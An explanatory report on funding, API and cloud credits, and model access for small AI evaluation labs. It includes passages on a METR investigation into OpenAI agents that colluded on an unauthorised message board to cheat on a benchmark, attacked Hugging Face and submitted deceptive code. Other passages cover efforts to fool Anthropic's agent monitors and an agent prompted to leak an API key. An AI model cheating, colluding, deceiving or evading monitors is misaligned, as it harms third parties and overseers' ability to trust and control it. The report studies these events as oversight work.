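# Industry funding and cloud credits for small independent AI evaluation labs

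## What evaluation labs do, what it costs and who pays

An AI evaluation lab is an organisation outside the AI developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train and release models. The lab tests what models can do, how they behave or how well their safeguards work. Each structured test is called an evaluation. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Some evaluation labs are nonprofits, and others are university groups or startups. Most are small, and many rely in part on money, free computing or free use of models from the companies whose models they test.

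*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) identifies six kinds of actor involved in AI evaluation: developers, evaluators, consumers, regulators, funders and the media. It notes that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when they take pay from the developers they evaluate or sell services to them. A conflict of interest is a financial or personal tie that could sway an evaluator's judgement or reasonably appear to. How much a tie matters depends a good deal on what the lab receives, which depends on what it needs to buy.

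### Three labs

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that tests AI agents, which are models with tools that let them work through computer tasks step by step. It wants to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. Its best-known measurement is the time horizon. Staff work out how long a human expert needs for each task, then have the agent try the same tasks and fit a curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human expert time, at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

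METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff evaluate a model. They connect it to a scaffold (the software that gives it tools and manages its steps), adjust the set-up on a small group of tasks, and then launch six independent runs on every task in a larger group, about 1,000 runs in all. This usually takes one to two weeks or more, rather than the one day it would take in theory, because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to check the runs in which the agent may have cheated.

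METR also assesses whole companies. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, staff studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that one researcher also spent weeks working inside Anthropic, trying to fool the software that monitors the company's agents. Outsiders who work inside a developer in this way, with access comparable to an employee's, are called embedded evaluators. METR relies mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, but it uses many free tokens from them.

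Epoch AI, also a nonprofit, studies trends in AI and builds benchmarks. It developed FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, with OpenAI, and MirrorCode, a programming benchmark, with METR. In MirrorCode, an agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code and match the original's output exactly. Donors supply most of Epoch's income, but Epoch AI's *Funders* also lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

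The third lab, a team at Princeton, runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares agents on cost as well as accuracy. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, running 21,730 rollouts for about $40,000. A rollout is one agent's attempt at one task. The count has since reached 26,597, according to Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, but the team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability. Foundations and university funds pay for HAL, and OpenAI and Google contributed credits for testing their own models.

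### Tokens, APIs and two kinds of credit

An outside lab rarely has a copy of a leading model. Instead, the lab's software sends text over the internet to a server through an application programming interface (API), and the server returns the model's reply. The developer charges for both by the token, a piece of text that Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates at an average of about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Output tokens, which the model writes, cost more than input tokens, which the lab sends, and Anthropic charges five times as much for them.

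API credits are a prepaid or free allowance for this kind of use. A lab draws on them with an API key, a secret code that identifies its account. The sums can be large. METR (2026) reported that thieves who stole a key in March 2026 used up about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had provided for free.

Cloud credits are an allowance for renting computers, storage and software from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. Labs need them because an agent runs commands, edits files and opens web pages, and a careful evaluator gives it a sealed-off machine to do so. The Princeton team spread its rollouts across hundreds of rented Azure machines. Other evaluations need specialised chips because the agent's task is to train a model. One run of MLE-bench, an OpenAI benchmark built from 75 machine-learning competitions, takes 1,800 hours on a graphics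 processor. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the rental at $2,700 and the whole run, including tokens, at about $5,500. API credits would cover only the tokens, which are about half the total.

The two kinds of credit can overlap. Amazon and Google also sell Anthropic's models on their own platforms and bill customers themselves, so a cloud credit may cover tokens, depending on its terms. Both kinds are in-kind support, meaning the lab receives goods or services rather than money, so it cannot use them to pay salaries.

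### Staff and human experts

Salaries are a serious constraint because the people who can design a good evaluation can also work for a developer. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that fundraising limits METR's recruiting to some degree, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering". METR told donors in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could use around $5 million in 2026. METR gets large amounts of model use free, so presumably most of that money would go on people.

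Labs also hire experts to write tasks, or to attempt them so that there is a human result for comparison. For its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR drew on professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents, with screen and sound recordings to deter cheating, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. The researchers kept 286 of roughly 460 attempts, discarding failures, attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools, and attempts on tasks outside the study.

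This cost rises as models improve. A task that takes a skilled person ten minutes no longer distinguishes between the best agents, so labs need longer tasks and people to attempt them. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours, a full working day, from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). For some tasks, METR has no reliable measurement of how long a person takes, so it uses an estimate.

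### The model bill

The charge for tokens follows a short formula:

**model bill = tasks × attempts per task × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)**

The token counts are per attempt. Repeated attempts matter because an agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time.

In an invented example, a lab wants six attempts at each of 150 tasks, or 900 attempts in total. Each attempt uses 2 million input tokens at $5 per million and 100,000 output tokens at $25 per million. The input costs $10 and the output $2.50, so each attempt costs $12.50 and all 900 cost $11,250.

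Anthropic charges those prices for Claude Opus 5. The newer Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, which would lower the bill to $9,000. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 and $40 for the company's most capable public model, which would raise the bill to $18,000.

Discounts change the total cost more than the choice of model does. The developer can cache text that software sends repeatedly. On Opus 5, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and a tenth of the normal price each time the text is reused. If nine tenths of the input in the example came from the cache and the lab paid to store the rest, input would cost $2.15 an attempt and the whole evaluation about $4,200. Anthropic also halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait. This suits question-and-answer tests better than agents, because each step an agent takes depends on the previous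 reply.

*CFAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on the finances of construction companies, with forty tasks and five attempts at each. The 200 runs used about 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the total is $57, which matches the paper's estimate for Claude Opus 4.8. The paper gives cost as the reason for filling its public leaderboard with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Three of those cost $5.14 in total.

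### Why longer tasks cost so much more

About 97% of the tokens in that benchmark were input, because an agent's model retains nothing between steps. At each step, the scaffold has to resend the instructions and every command and result so far.

If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the history is 88,000 tokens long after 44 steps. The agent resends the history at every step, so by then it has sent about 2 million tokens in total, as in the invented example. This total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so an attempt with 88 steps sends nearly 8 million. Without caching, that attempt costs about $44 instead of $12.50, and the evaluation costs nearly $40,000. Some scaffolds shorten the history as they go, which slows the growth.

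*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the token use of eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The agents used on the order of 1,000 times as many tokens as models that answered coding questions or chatted about code. It is also hard for a lab to budget accurately in advance, because token use could differ by up to a factor of 30 between two runs on the same problem, and the models underestimated their own use when asked to predict it.

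More recent tasks are far longer than those in the invented example. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, the average input per attempt ranged from 23 million to 259 million tokens, depending on the model and operating system. At $5 per million tokens, the highest average comes to almost $1,300 per attempt, or about $280 if 90% of the input is cached. Per-token prices are also a poor guide to which model will cost the most to run. GPT-6 Astra costs more per token than Claude Opus 5, but it used fewer tokens and cost less overall on every operating system.

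Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics program in a 14-hour run that cost $251, and that a run on one of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600. By comparison, many programming benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task. Epoch AI now runs 30 MirrorCode tasks three times for each model on its leaderboard and allows up to 10 billion tokens per attempt. Testing one model would cost about $22,600 if each of the 90 attempts cost $251, or $234,000 if each cost $2,600.

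Testing one agent on eight benchmarks from HAL costs a median of about $800 in API fees, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). A university group can afford that, but it struggles to pay for testing every new model and repeating each test often enough to trust the results. Hugging Face estimates that running everything in HAL eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. The speaker in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities costs perhaps millions of dollars a year. The speaker also said that any given capability soon gets much cheaper to run. Waiting would save a lab money, but by then many more people could use the capability.

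### Gifts, grants and contracts

A lab can cover these costs with in-kind support or with money, which may come as a gift, a grant or a contract. A gift, or donation, does not oblige the lab to deliver a particular piece of work, though the donor may earmark it. In July 2026, for example, the funder Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $600,000 for computing alone. A grant funds research that the recipient has usually proposed, and the recipient usually keeps control of the results. METR supported Epoch's work on MirrorCode with a grant. A contract pays for an agreed piece of work, and its terms may give the payer rights over the results. METR has a small contract with the European AI Office for technical advice.

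Whether funding is called a grant or a contract is a limited guide to an evaluator's independence. Grants can carry conditions as strict as a contract's, and evaluators can be free to publish under a contract. Editorial control, the power to decide what a lab publishes and how it words it, matters more. Epoch, for instance, asks whether it will keep full editorial independence before it takes on paid work.

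Funding packages can also combine several forms of support. In *Closing the Evaluation Gap in Agentic AI*, Snorkel AI, a company that works on AI training data, commits $3 million to benchmark builders. Winning teams may get cash, expert help with producing data, or engineering support, and partner companies are adding credits for their platforms. In pooled funding, several funders give money to a separate body that chooses the evaluators.

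| Form of support | Who gives it | What it buys | What the giver may ask in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | Foundations, individuals, donor funds | Anything, including salaries | Progress reports; spending on a named purpose |
| Grant | Foundations, governments, companies, sometimes another lab | A research project: staff, experts, computing | A proposal, reports, often a public result |
| Contract | Developers, government bodies, investors | An agreed product, such as a benchmark or a test of one model | Delivery on time; confidentiality; rights over data or results |
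| API credits | Developers | Tokens for that developer's own models | Use for the stated research, within the developer's rules |
| Cloud credits | Cloud providers | Rented machines, storage and software; sometimes tokens | Use of that provider's platform; a project description |
| Access to unreleased models | Developers | Tests that the public version would not allow | Secrecy, security measures, sight of a draft before publication |
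| Expert or engineering help | Companies with data or software businesses | Tasks, human answers, working code | An open benchmark; credit for the giver |
| Pooled funding | Several payers, through a separate body | Any of the above | Accountability to that body and not to a single payer |

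## Free model access and API credits from the companies under test

A lab can get free use of a model by applying to a developer's public programme or by agreeing terms privately with the developer. The public programmes are open to many researchers, but they give small sums and cover only models that anyone can pay to use. Private arrangements require the developer's invitation or consent, but they can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars and may include unreleased models.

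### The public programmes

OpenAI revised its Researcher Access Program and reopened it in February 2025. Researchers can apply for up to $1,000 in API credits to study subjects such as misuse, robustness and alignment, which concerns whether a model's aims match what people want. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* says staff check that a proposal fits the programme's priorities and that the applicant and institution are genuine. OpenAI particularly wants to support researchers with little money of their own.

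Anthropic's usual award is also $1,000. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* limits the credits to safety and alignment topics the company considers high priority, and mentions larger awards in "rare special cases". Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month. It does not reply to unsuccessful applicants, and it reserves the right to reject anyone for any reason.

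Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* page restricts the Gemini Academic Program to people at academic institutions or academic research organisations. A June 2026 copy of the page at Tech Dev Notes (2026) lists evaluations and benchmarks first among the research areas that interest Google, and says the program offers higher rate limits along with the credits. A rate limit caps how much a customer can send in a given time, often in tokens per minute.

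| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual sum | Up to $1,000 | $1,000 | No published figure |
| Who can apply | Researchers at academic or other research organisations; nonprofits that do research | Researchers working on AI safety and alignment | Academic researchers, including staff and PhD students |
| When staff review applications | Every three months | First Monday of each month | Monthly |
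| Models | Any public model | Standard public models | Gemini models available through the API |
| How the credits can end | They expire after 12 months; OpenAI can suspend the account | Anthropic can act against an account that breaks its usage rules | Google can remove access and credits at its discretion |

Without caching, $1,000 in credits would pay for 80 of the 900 attempts in the previous section's invented example. The same amount would typically cover one agent on eight HAL benchmarks, but only three of the $251 MirrorCode runs. This is enough for a student's project or a pilot study, but a lab that tests every major new model would need to find most of its budget elsewhere.

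The timetable is also awkward for testing a model soon after release. A researcher who applies to OpenAI in April waits for the June review and then another four to six weeks for the credits. OpenAI may have released a newer model by then. Anthropic's monthly review is quicker, and Anthropic suggests that applicants who cannot wait buy credits in the meantime.

OpenAI does not extend or top up an existing award, but recipients who run out of credits can apply again and describe their progress. Researchers who change university cannot take their credits with them. Recipients have to request higher rate limits separately, and those on a free account must first register a payment card, even though the credits will cover the bill. Anthropic lets a research programme with many members share one account, so that the organisers can divide the credits and add or remove people.

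R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes a newer OpenAI programme that gives academics a free ChatGPT subscription, training and hands-on support for scientific work. This may save researchers time on coding or reading, but it does not replace API credits for evaluations in which software has to send thousands of requests and record the replies.

### What the usage rules forbid

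Free credits come with the same usage rules as paid ones. This is a problem for evaluation labs, which may test whether a model will help with a cyberattack by asking it to. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Jailbreaking, a common way to red-team AI models, means wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. A researcher's requests in either case can look much like a criminal's to the developer's monitoring software.

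Receiving credits from Anthropic does not exempt researchers from its usage rules. The company's Trust & Safety team acts when the share of an organisation's prompts that break the rules reaches a threshold, whatever the reason for sending them. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption through an internal process. People who study jailbreaks can also apply to Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays for reports of flaws in its safeguards.

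OpenAI also holds safety researchers to its ordinary rules. If it warns them or suspends their access by mistake, they can appeal through its help centre. An appeal may eventually restore the account, but a lab in the middle of an evaluation could lose weeks. The company whose model is under test decides the appeal, just as Anthropic decides on its own exemptions.

### The proposal for a safe harbour

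A safe harbour is a promise to protect people who follow agreed rules. Security researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software often have one. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for the same protection for outside AI evaluators. According to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford University's HAI institute, software testers have voluntary promises from companies, established norms for disclosing flaws and legal safeguards from the US Department of Justice, while AI safety researchers lack comparable protection. For example, Stanford HAI pointed out that company policies did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to national security.

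In the version of the proposal summarised in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, companies would promise not to sue over good-faith research, even if it exposed them to criticism. In return, researchers would have to preserve privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the company's business. Even with that promise, a lab that relies on free credits would be vulnerable, since a developer can stop an evaluation by closing the lab's account.

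Progress since then has been limited. In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted material. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that supporters of AI research asked the Copyright Office for an exemption and did not get one. The Office and the Department of Justice both acknowledged the gap in protection, but some research techniques may still create liability under section 1201 or anti-hacking law. Non-security research, such as testing a model for bias, looks particularly exposed if it involves bypassing encryption.

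HackerOne, a security company that organises outside testing, launched its own framework in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes it as a shared standard that gives researchers clear authorisation and legal protection. It extends a safe harbour the company introduced in 2022, according to SecurityBrief UK's *HackerOne launches safe harbour to protect AI testers* (2026). The framework presumably helps only where an AI system's owner adopts it, because the protection comes from the owner's permission.

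### Access by invitation

Anthropic reserves access to unreleased models for what it calls "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships" and does not offer it through its public form.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR free model access and tokens. METR uses the tokens for evaluations and for its everyday research and engineering, including work unrelated to testing the company that supplied them. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR also received nonpublic information about how companies use their most capable models internally.

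Private access can include a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which developers often hide from customers. An evaluator who can read this reasoning has a better chance of finding out why a model cheated on a task. Private access can also include a version of the model without its usual safeguards, which lets a lab measure what the model could do if someone got past them.

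METR treats both as sensitive, along with unreleased models, and restricts them to particular staff. It has stricter protections for a fourth category of information, such as training methods, release dates and internal incidents. A small lab that wants this access may therefore first need to spend money on security, which free tokens don't cover.

### What free credits are worth

Labs and developers usually value credits at list price, which is what a customer would pay for the same use. The credits normally cost the developer less than that, because the list price includes a share of training and staff costs plus profit, while an extra request uses only some electricity and some time on chips the developer already owns or rents.

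The developer's cost also depends on how busy those chips are. If they would otherwise sit idle, the developer pays for little more than the electricity. If it is short of computing capacity and has to turn customers away, each free token takes the place of one it could have sold, so the true cost approaches the list price.

Suppose a developer gives a lab $100,000 in API credits, and running the model costs the developer 40 cents for each dollar of list price. The gift costs the developer $40,000 if the lab uses all the credits and $30,000 if a quarter of them expire, but both sides can report a gift of $100,000 in either case. These numbers are invented, and developers do not usually publish the real ones.

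The value of credits to the lab may differ from their list price. A lab that receives $100,000 in credits but would have bought only $20,000 worth of tokens saves $20,000. The other $80,000 worth may still improve its research, for example by allowing more repeated attempts, but it does not free up money for salaries. An unreleased model may have no list price, so any dollar figure for access to it is a guess based on similar models.

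A lab depends on free tokens to the extent that replacing them would be expensive or impossible, whatever they cost the company that gives them. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but it would face a large bill if they stopped supplying tokens. A donor could cover that bill, as one has covered computing for Epoch AI, but could not buy access to an unreleased model or raise a rate limit that the developer controls. An evaluator that refuses all cash from AI companies can therefore still need their cooperation to do its most important work.

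### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let outsiders study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who was contracting with METR. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The team took no payment, in line with METR's standard policy for such assessments, but the policy allows free API credits. They estimated that they used about $400,000 worth of credits in six days at OpenAI's premises, 400 times the usual award from the public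 programmes.

They needed so many tokens because they could not read the evidence themselves. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They used agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts. Twelve searches covered the full set, each for a particular behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with records.

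The rate limit mattered nearly as much as the credits. OpenAI first allowed 40 million tokens a minute, then, at the team's request, raised the limit to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third. If the average transcript were 5 million tokens long, twelve passes through all 1,300 would take more than 32 hours at the first limit and a little over three at the last. That difference could determine whether a two-day visit left enough time for the analysis. OpenAI also had to turn off its cybersecurity content filters, which had interfered with the team's work.

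OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. OpenAI said it chose 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not examine this earlier and later activity.

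The agreement listed seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, such as how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal what they did. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to fix the problems.

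OpenAI originally planned for two days. The team's first selection of about 80 transcripts grew to about 285, but the investigators did not know how much was missing. During the second visit, they sampled 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and at first the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

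The team had asked for broader data on 3 August. OpenAI replied that assembling it would take substantial extra time, and chose to let the work go ahead with the gaps described in the report. After a draft described how large the gaps were, OpenAI invited the team back for a third visit and supplied much fuller data, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The frank draft probably led to better evidence, although OpenAI could have refused at each stage.

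OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the public report except the general scope and terms of the agreement. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also edited the drafts' structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

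Wijk and colleagues acknowledged the pressure this created. METR needs good working relationships with developers, and the team did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

#### The limits the investigators reported

Most of the limitations they described concern the evidence and the AI agents that analysed it. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, including one that left a large amount of data out of an early chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. When one of the studied agents submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description, the analysis agent did not state explicitly that this was deceptive.

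GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught them. They could not test the internal model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers could not use it either. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes Greenblatt half-jokingly calling the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

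Free credits for OpenAI's models may have made this problem worse, since the credits could not be used for other companies' models. Readers on the forum LessWrong asked whether the team could have used Claude or an open-weight model as a check. The report does not settle this. OpenAI would have had an obvious reason not to want confidential transcripts sent to a competitor's servers, but that objection would not apply to an open-weight model run on OpenAI's own machines.

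#### Criticism of the terms

Some of the sharpest criticism came from the same forum, in comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One reader thought the team was far too small and its scope far too narrow, and asked why no outsiders were investigating the agents' access to OpenAI's own systems. Another argued that OpenAI's power to redact gave it broad editorial control, and that the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". This reader praised the investigators' work but noted that their future access and free tokens depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents, required by law if companies would not agree.

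OpenAI can reasonably be defended. Platformer pointed out that the company let the researchers in voluntarily and had no obligation to publish this much detail. OpenAI also invited them back twice and gave them unredacted transcripts. Another LessWrong commenter accepted that many questions remained but thought the outside report was much better than having only the company's account. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed its own analysis. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no remit to check its claims.

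The critics' objections to the report's scope and redactions are stronger than their objection to the credits. If a foundation had paid the $400,000, OpenAI would still have chosen the dates, held the data and decided what the public could read. The report can support conclusions about how the agents behaved during a few days in July, but not about whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, because the agreement excluded that question.

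### Three weeks of stolen credits

Free credits can also weaken a lab's financial controls. The theft of METR's API key, mentioned in the previous section, began when a researcher ran agents on a personal rented machine. A fault in the researcher's software silently disabled the login check, leaving the machine open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the machine, prompted an agent to reveal the key, and used METR's account for three weeks.

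Attackers with a stolen METR API key used an average of nearly $29,000 in AI credits a day at list price. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that the $600,000 total was the credits' commercial value, not a direct financial loss.

METR gave three reasons for not noticing, in its account of 31 August 2026:

- Its evaluations normally use huge numbers of tokens. Tests of unreleased models also produce many odd error messages about rate limits, often when use is not actually high, so staff had grown used to them.
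- Its internal dashboard did not show every user the requests that the developer had blocked for exceeding a rate limit.
- It was not paying, so there was no natural ceiling on spending, and at the time nobody could set a limit on keys of this kind.

Only the last of these comes directly from the credits being free, but it is probably the most important, because a lab paying for its own access would have had a budget to exhaust or an invoice to question. Staff eventually noticed that no evaluation explained the rise in use. They traced it to the researcher's machine, revoked that person's access and told the developer.

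METR has since added spending alerts where it can and begun monitoring for unusual key use. It also hired a security lead, partly in response to a separate campaign in May by attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models. Valuable access makes a small lab a more attractive target, and the lab has to pay for the extra protection in cash. METR showed its account of the incidents to several of the AI companies it works with before publishing, and made minor wording changes after their feedback.

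### Accounting for support that is not money

MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, shows how an organisation can report in-kind support. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists non-cash donations separately from cash and names each donor, usually with a date and an estimated value. The March 2026 entry is $120,000 of access to ChatGPT Pro and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Earlier entries include a $100,000 award from Google's Gemini Academic Program in November 2025 and $35,000 in Anthropic API credits in late 2024.

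The Google award shows that a recipient can get far more than the $1,000 typical of the other two programmes, and that a nonprofit outside a university can qualify. The cash donations to the recipient listed on the page for 2025 total about $20.9 million, so Google's award was equivalent to about 0.5% of them. A small lab could depend heavily on an award of the same size.

The list gives no value for research grants from Thinking Machines, another AI developer, and omits how MATS estimated the other amounts and what conditions came with them. The list is still more systematic than the available information about METR's tokens. On its funding page, METR calls them "significant" but gives no total, and the two large figures from 2026 come from its reports on a single investigation and a theft.

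## Cloud credits for universities and startups

Cloud credits can pay for the machines that agents work on and, if a lab tests an open-weight model, the processors that run it. A research group can apply to a cloud provider's academic programme, go through its university or, if it is a company, join a startup programme. The United States also has a public scheme that distributes computing resources donated by companies.

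### Applying to a provider directly

Google's academic awards are small. In 2024, Google offered up to $5,000 in credits to faculty, postdoctoral researchers and researchers at nonprofit labs, and up to $1,000 to PhD students. The credits lasted 365 days. Google described the programme to applicants as seed funding "not designed to fully fund research". For-profit companies could not apply. A nonprofit could, but its mission had to be expanding academic research and open scientific knowledge, which might exclude a lab that keeps many of its results confidential. Applicants can send a proposal and a cost estimate at any time of year, and they usually wait six to eight weeks for a decision, according to Google's *Application guidelines*.

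Amazon Web Services (AWS) limits students to $5,000 in cloud credits but sets no cap for faculty and research staff. All applicants must belong to an accredited research institution. AWS usually takes 90 to 120 days to review an application and does not offer a faster review.

AWS rejects applications for general lab funding. A project must be a workshop or tutorial, a repeatable solution that others can share, or a "proof of concept or benchmark for comparison". The last category mainly means tests of how well research work runs in Amazon's cloud, so a team that wants to test AI models would probably do better to stress the reusable software it plans to publish.

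AWS says it may also give researchers less than they request, in some cases to encourage the use of spot instances, which are spare machines that it rents out at a discount and can take back at short notice. For rented machines, the research credits cover only spot instances and on-demand instances, which cost more but don't carry that risk. Spot instances suit short tasks better, because an agent that loses its machine 20 hours into a day-long task has to start again unless the lab has saved its progress.

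Amazon has a separate programme for nonprofits outside academia. TechSoup, which helps charities obtain technology, offers the programme's AWS credits to several types of US tax-exempt organisation.

Microsoft's main public offer to AI researchers is $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud, provided through the national scheme described below. Microsoft's *How to apply* lists its call for closer research partnerships under that scheme as closed. Microsoft promises further opportunities but gives no date. Voltage Park, a much smaller company that rents out graphics processors (GPUs), also contributes through the scheme. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) says the company is giving one million hours on Nvidia's H100, a powerful GPU for AI work.

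### Going through a university

A university can obtain credits in bulk and run its own competition for them. Stanford HAI's *Google Cloud Credit Grants* offer up to $100,000 a project, 20 times Google's 2024 limit for an individual academic. Applicants write one paragraph to request up to $5,000, at most one page for up to $20,000, and at most two pages for larger amounts. Stanford gives priority to small and medium projects, and may not grant a request in full because demand has grown so much. The latest call closed on 16 September 2026.

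Stanford HAI judges how well a project fits its research themes, how exciting it is, whether it will bring departments together, and whether it needs the cloud. It does not attempt a detailed technical review. Students need a faculty member's backing. Winners have one year to use the credits, with no extensions, and must then report their results, publications and credit use.

A gift from Google pays for the scheme, but Stanford chooses the winners, so a researcher who wants to test Google's Gemini models doesn't need Google's approval for the project. Google's commercial interests still affect the selection, because Stanford prefers projects that make distinctive use of Google Cloud, including "particular Google services".

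The University of Washington's scheme also favours Amazon. UW eScience Institute's *AWS Cloud Credits for Research* offers up to $10,000 in credits to projects that are new to AWS, and they must use them within six months. A lab that already runs its evaluations on AWS would not qualify.

### Startup programmes

Google, Amazon and Microsoft run separate credit programmes for startups. Award size generally depends on how far the company has developed and who has invested in it. An evaluation startup may have to rely on these programmes, since Google's academic programme excludes companies and Amazon's requires an accredited institution.

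These programmes are largely a way to win customers. A startup that builds its product on free credits may later spend far more than it received. The terms for all AWS promotional credits describe them as "merely" an incentive to use AWS services.

When Amazon gives credits for an agreed project, the same terms let it tie them to milestones and ask for progress reports. If a company uses the credits on work for a government body, including a public university, it must tell that body how much Amazon is contributing and pass on the full value as a discount. The company must also take steps to ensure that the credits do not improperly influence its objectivity. The terms place no equivalent duty on a startup that evaluates models for a private client.

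Lelapa AI, a South African startup backed by venture capital, trained InkubaLM, a small language model for African languages, on eight GPUs paid for with free Azure credits, then tested it on six tasks. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined this project and 11 others in Africa in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. Lelapa published independently and kept ownership of its model, but the researchers rated its control over its computing as only partial because Microsoft could withdraw the credits. They thought Lelapa's venture funding offered some protection.

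| Scheme | Largest award | Who can apply | Time to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, academic (2024 terms) | $5,000; $1,000 for PhD students | Academics and nonprofit research institutions in listed countries | 365 days |
| Amazon, academic | $5,000 for students; no cap for faculty and staff | Faculty, research staff and graduate students at accredited institutions | One year |
| Stanford HAI, with Google credits | $100,000 | Stanford researchers | One year |
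| University of Washington, with Amazon credits | $10,000 | Research projects new to AWS | Six months |
| National AI Research Resource | Depends on the resource | US universities, nonprofits, public bodies, and small companies with federal grants | One year |

### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers in the United States access to government supercomputers and to computing, software and models from companies. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024. Government Executive (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. By September 2026 it had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF.

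NSF is paying $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Bruch (2026) writes in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* that the centre will coordinate the organisations that supply resources, run a national portal and support users. Federal agencies, universities and companies will still have to provide the computing itself.

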